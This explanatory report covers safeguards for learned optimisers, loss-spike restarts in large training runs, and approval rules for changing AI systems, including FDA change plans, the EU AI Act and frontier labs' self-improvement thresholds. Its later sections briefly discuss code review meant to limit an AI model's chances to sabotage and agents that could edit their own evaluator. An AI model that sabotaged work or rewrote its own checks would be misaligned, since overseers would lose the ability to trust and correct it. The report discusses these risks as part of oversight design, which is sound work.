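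The guard extended successful training from about 1,000 steps to millions. On one dataset, however, the guarded optimiser began to diverge after 20,000 steps. Vítků and colleagues suspected that the two losses had become so close that noise from the ten batches decided the comparison, and using more batches fixed the problem. Noise can mislead greedy acceptance in the same way, though here the comparisons take place within a single training run.

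### Convergence by construction

A safeguard can block useful steps, and its checks take computation. *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, by Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), replaces the check with a restriction on the learned part. Each step is a proven step plus a learned correction, and the corrections must shrink exponentially.

In the example, the proven step halves x. Let the learned correction at step t be at most 3.5 × 0.5<sup>t</sup>, counting from zero. The first correction can then take x from 1 all the way to −3, the move that the safeguard refused. But later corrections shrink as fast as the proven step converges, so after T steps the distance from zero is at most

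0.5<sup>T</sup> × (1 + 7T)

which is about 0.0001 after 20 steps. Martin and colleagues also prove the converse. Apart from some odd cases, every algorithm that converges at the baseline's rate has this form, so the restriction excludes hardly anything worth having.

The baseline must converge exponentially fast, which requires a suitable loss function, though not always a convex one. The experiments solve systems of linear equations and a control problem. The paper also cites an earlier method that works for general smooth functions. In training neural networks, that method beat finely tuned Adam, the rule AdamW is based on, but it guarantees only that the slope goes to zero, which can happen at a poor solution.

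A controller may have time for only 20 steps, so a guarantee of eventual convergence is of little use to it. In *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025) learn only step sizes, momentum and a few other settings for a fixed number of steps. A second program computes the worst result these settings could give on any problem in a stated class, and training penalises settings with a bad worst case. Individual steps may make the solution worse, as long as the final result is good. Ten training problems were enough in each experiment. The guarantee covers only convex problems.

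### PAC-Bayes bounds

Another approach is to certify a learned optimiser statistically, on a sample of problems. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to an optimiser that draws its weights at random from a probability distribution. Researchers fix one distribution before seeing the sample problems, and training produces another. The further training has moved the distribution, the more it may have overfitted. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average failure rate on new problems is at most

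measured rate + √([KL + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N)

where N is the number of sample problems and KL measures the distance between the two distributions. Suppose an optimiser misses its accuracy target on 2% of 1,000 problems, KL is 20 and δ is 5%. The bound then allows a failure rate of about 14% on new problems.

A bound on the failure rate can't distinguish an optimiser that barely meets the target from one that is a million times more accurate. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) therefore bounds a measure based on the logarithm of the error, which stays informative when errors are tiny. The paper still describes formal performance guarantees for learned optimisers as an open challenge.

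Sambharya and colleagues object that such bounds allow an arbitrarily bad result on any single problem, and that they require new problems to come from the same source as the sample. Both objections matter for a company that trains one very large model. It can't afford a thousand sample runs of that size, and a good average over many runs helps little if its only run fails.

### Tuning settings during a run

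Safe online tuning adjusts a setting such as the learning rate during a run while limiting how far performance can fall. Population based training does not limit this drop. The learned step sizes in *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) are often far larger than classical theory allows. If one of them increases the objective by more than a set factor, the program switches to the default step size for the rest of the run. This safeguard adds at most one update per run, so it takes much less computation than comparing two optimisers at every step.

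It can be hard to tell whether the learning or the safeguard produced a gain. *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026) reports a difficult problem on which the weighted count of function evaluations fell from 1,491 to 543. The improvement came from a hand-written recovery routine, and the method accepted no neural predictions. A learned step did help in another case, but the researchers had found that case by screening for a favourable one.

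Online tuning of large models has weaker protection. *COPUS* (2026) changes the batch size while a language model trains. The loss jumped at some of these changes and recovered within a few steps without intervention, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that it will always recover.

### Why the guarantee thins out in deep learning

A neural network's loss is not convex. Vítků and colleagues say that for such losses their guard leads to a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but may be much worse than the best solution. A step that lowers the loss immediately can also lead to a worse local minimum than the step it replaced would have.

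Noise is probably the bigger practical problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. During most of the second phase of that model's training, the loss fell from 1.01 to 0.98 over about 190,000 steps. A rule that required a 10% cut at every step would have rejected all of them. The loss fell by an average of about 0.00000016 per step, while it normally fluctuated by around 0.01 from batch to batch. Scoring two proposals on the same batches cancels part of this noise, but a guard would still need a lot of data to determine which of two sensible steps was better.

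Even perfect convergence concerns only the training loss. When Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers with settings tuned for AdamW, the learned optimisers tended to overfit and needed stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) to do well on new images. A fallback rule can't detect overfitting, because the training loss looks fine.

Choosing a fallback also involves a compromise between performance and guaranteed convergence. Vítků and colleagues got considerably better results with Adam as the fallback than with plain SGD, but a fallback can provide a convergence guarantee only if it has one itself.

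### What large training runs use

No large production run is publicly known to use a neural network as its optimiser. Moudgil and colleagues say that learned optimisers have had limited practical adoption, and they hope that theirs will eventually train foundation models. In Huang and colleagues' test on their largest language model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the hand-designed optimiser Muon achieved the lowest loss.

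Discovered formulas such as Lion have got further into practical use. Google has used Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on its search ads. According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, MosaicML also used it to train MPT-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. That run covered a trillion tokens without a loss spike, though MosaicML had also changed the architecture to make training more stable.

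A discovered formula can go through the same checks as any other candidate before a run begins. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents write optimisers in a restricted language. A compiler rejects programs whose parts don't fit together, and the final choice depends on longer training runs, because short ones can favour brittle designs. AdamW still updates the model's input and output layers and any parameters that aren't matrices.

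The largest documented runs mostly use hand-designed rules. All six K2-Horizon models used AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

### Loss spikes and restarts

Developers watch for loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) instead of using a fallback rule. K2-Horizon's monitor runs every 30 minutes. If the loss has stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once, it restarts training from the last checkpoint before the spike began. A looser test only triggers an alert. Both tests use fixed thresholds, which engineers have to reset when the normal loss changes, as it did when the largest model moved to new data.

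The monitor catches gross failures after they happen and then runs the same optimiser again, but it doesn't check that ordinary steps make progress. Some spikes also need no response. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model, describes rolling back only for wide spikes and continuing through narrow ones.

On the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times during pre-training, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Restarting from step 196,000 got training past that point, but about 1,000 steps later the run restarted more than forty times from a single checkpoint. The developers set no limit on such repeats because an engineer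 can tell from them that a checkpoint is bad and then decide how far to go back.

Some older runs also skipped the data that preceded a spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested this by skipping unusually high-loss batches and restoring an earlier optimiser state, and found that this only delayed the spikes. The likely cause was instability in the model and optimiser rather than particular batches.

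*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces some spikes to Adam exceeding 2/L, the learning rate limit that keeps gradient descent safe. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When gradients stay small for a while, this average shrinks and the steps grow until they pass the limit. Making the average respond faster reduced the number of spikes in a 187-million-parameter model.

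## Rules that require changes to be declared or approved

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, and companies can drop them at any time. However, a company may need approval or a new assessment before it changes a medical device in the United States or, once new rules apply, a high-risk AI system in the European Union. The leading AI laboratories also have policies for models that could automate AI research, but these policies are voluntary and concern much larger steps than a single code change.

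### Medical software that changes after approval

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. This is a long delay for software that could retrain every month.

A predetermined change control plan avoids the repeated applications. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Afterwards the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current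 guidance, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A method for developing, validating and releasing them, including the test data and the criteria for passing.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Under its plan, the company will retrain the software twice a year on scans from new hospitals and release a new version only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of strokes detected lies entirely above 90%. The test set contains 400 scans of stroke patients. A version that detects 376 of the strokes (94%) passes because its interval starts at about 91%, but one that detects 368 (92%) fails because its interval starts at about 89%. The company then records the failure and keeps the old version. If it wants the software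 to detect brain tumours as well, it has to apply again, because the plan can't extend the software to a new purpose.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 together with a plan for later changes.

FDA allows plans for both automatic and manual updates, and the manufacturer must state which it intends to use. Software may therefore in principle retrain and update itself, but only within the plan. FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough to verify and validate. Retraining on new scans meets that condition fairly easily. A plan that let a coding agent rewrite the software in any way that raised the score probably would not, because nobody could describe the changes in advance.

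### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

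The Act has separate rules for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them and their effect on performance at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data for later training.

For example, the provider of a recruitment tool might state that the tool will retrain each month on new applications and keep its accuracy within a set range. That retraining would need no new assessment. The provider would need a new assessment if an agent then rewrote the tool to score applicants' social media posts as well, and this affected compliance. A customer that makes a substantial modification can take on the provider's legal duties.

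These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the EU adopted amendments that postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

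Most systems on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to avoid large changes or to describe them as small ones.

The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a product is released. The rule on substantial modification therefore does not cover an agent that rewrites training code inside a laboratory, however many changes it makes.

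### The laboratories' thresholds

Three leading laboratories have set capability thresholds for automated AI research and promised stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
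|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Safeguards before deployment |
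| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Safeguards during development, which halts until OpenAI has defined them |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
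| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with a higher level of security |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when it named Astra the first model to reach the Critical level. Astra reached that level for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement.

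None of the three companies' frameworks sets rules for accepting or rejecting individual code or architecture changes. Anthropic mentions code review only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It recommends review to limit an AI model's opportunities for sabotage, so reviewers would look for hidden harm rather than check whether a change improves performance.

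Anthropic's internal practice goes further than its policy requires. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block a harmful action. The policy requires Anthropic to follow the practices it describes in such a report or to report noteworthy departures. Anthropic could therefore relax its code review, but it would have to disclose a significant change, usually in the next report.

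Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic's second criterion is a doubling in the pace of progress, which means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If the company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is roughly ninefold, and doubling the pace would raise it to about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic notes that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

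It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out for an earlier version of the threshold was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

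Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. With the ninefold baseline, that would give a gain of about 76 instead of 81. Few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to distinguish these gains. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

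On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, but that readers can't assess the claim in the filing because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

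Acting on a forecast makes sense here, since an acceleration appears in benchmark results only after the research behind it is done. But it leaves a gap in the policy, because external review of a heavily redacted risk report is required when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not named such a model. The company says it is still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed a goal tied to the threshold by building an automated system to look for ways around its models' protections against misuse.

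At the end of November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and that he said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and meanwhile found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

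Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous capabilities were six generations away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add only 84 days. Those days could still be useful if evaluators had enough access to test each model properly and the authority to extend the wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would combine such speed limits with risk assessments, audits and evaluators based inside the companies.

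### Routine automation or recursive self-improvement?

Capability thresholds measure how much AI speeds up research as a whole, so they don't identify systems that improve themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code but has no noticeable effect on the pace of AI progress, so it would not meet any threshold. On the other hand, a laboratory could double its pace by giving every engineer a good coding assistant, without any system rewriting itself.

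The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, is trying to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement more directly. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to do this and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations seems promising because a company can check what a system is allowed to change much more easily than it can measure the pace of progress. A program that tunes a learning rate would then need little oversight, an agent that can edit its own search procedure would need more, and one that can also edit its evaluator would need the most.

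The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. The institute plans to develop risk-management guidance with AI developers and researchers.

### Is it enough to specify changes in advance?

The best reason to specify changes in advance is that a company must choose its acceptance rule before seeing the results. It can't relax the rule for a version it has spent months on, or pick the one measure that happened to improve. An outside reviewer can also examine the test while there is still time to correct it. Once the rule is in place, good updates reach users sooner because they don't each have to wait for a decision.

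One objection to describing each change in advance is that it is too slow for systems that write code. Autoresearch can try 100 edits in a night, and the most valuable are often those that nobody thought of. A plan could instead limit which parts of the code may be edited, as Google did when it let AlphaEvolve rewrite a function that only ranks machines. The manufacturer would describe the permitted inputs and outputs, and the agent could write any code that kept to them. A regulator would still have to accept a description of these limits instead of one for each change.

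There is stronger evidence for the opposite objection, that the rules are too easy to satisfy. In an FDA plan, the manufacturer proposes the test, although FDA can refuse it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment without an outside body. OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached its self-improvement thresholds. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity capabilities, but none assessed self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has reached the threshold.

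None of these rules limits errors over a long run of changes, so even a strict reviewer would have no such limit to enforce. FDA comes closest because it requires manufacturers to consider the combined effect of their planned changes, but it sets no maximum probability of releasing a bad update. The risk of releasing at least one useless update therefore still grows with the number of updates in a plan, and bio-creep remains possible. A manufacturer could already write an error budget into its plan, and FDA could ask for one without changing the basic procedure.
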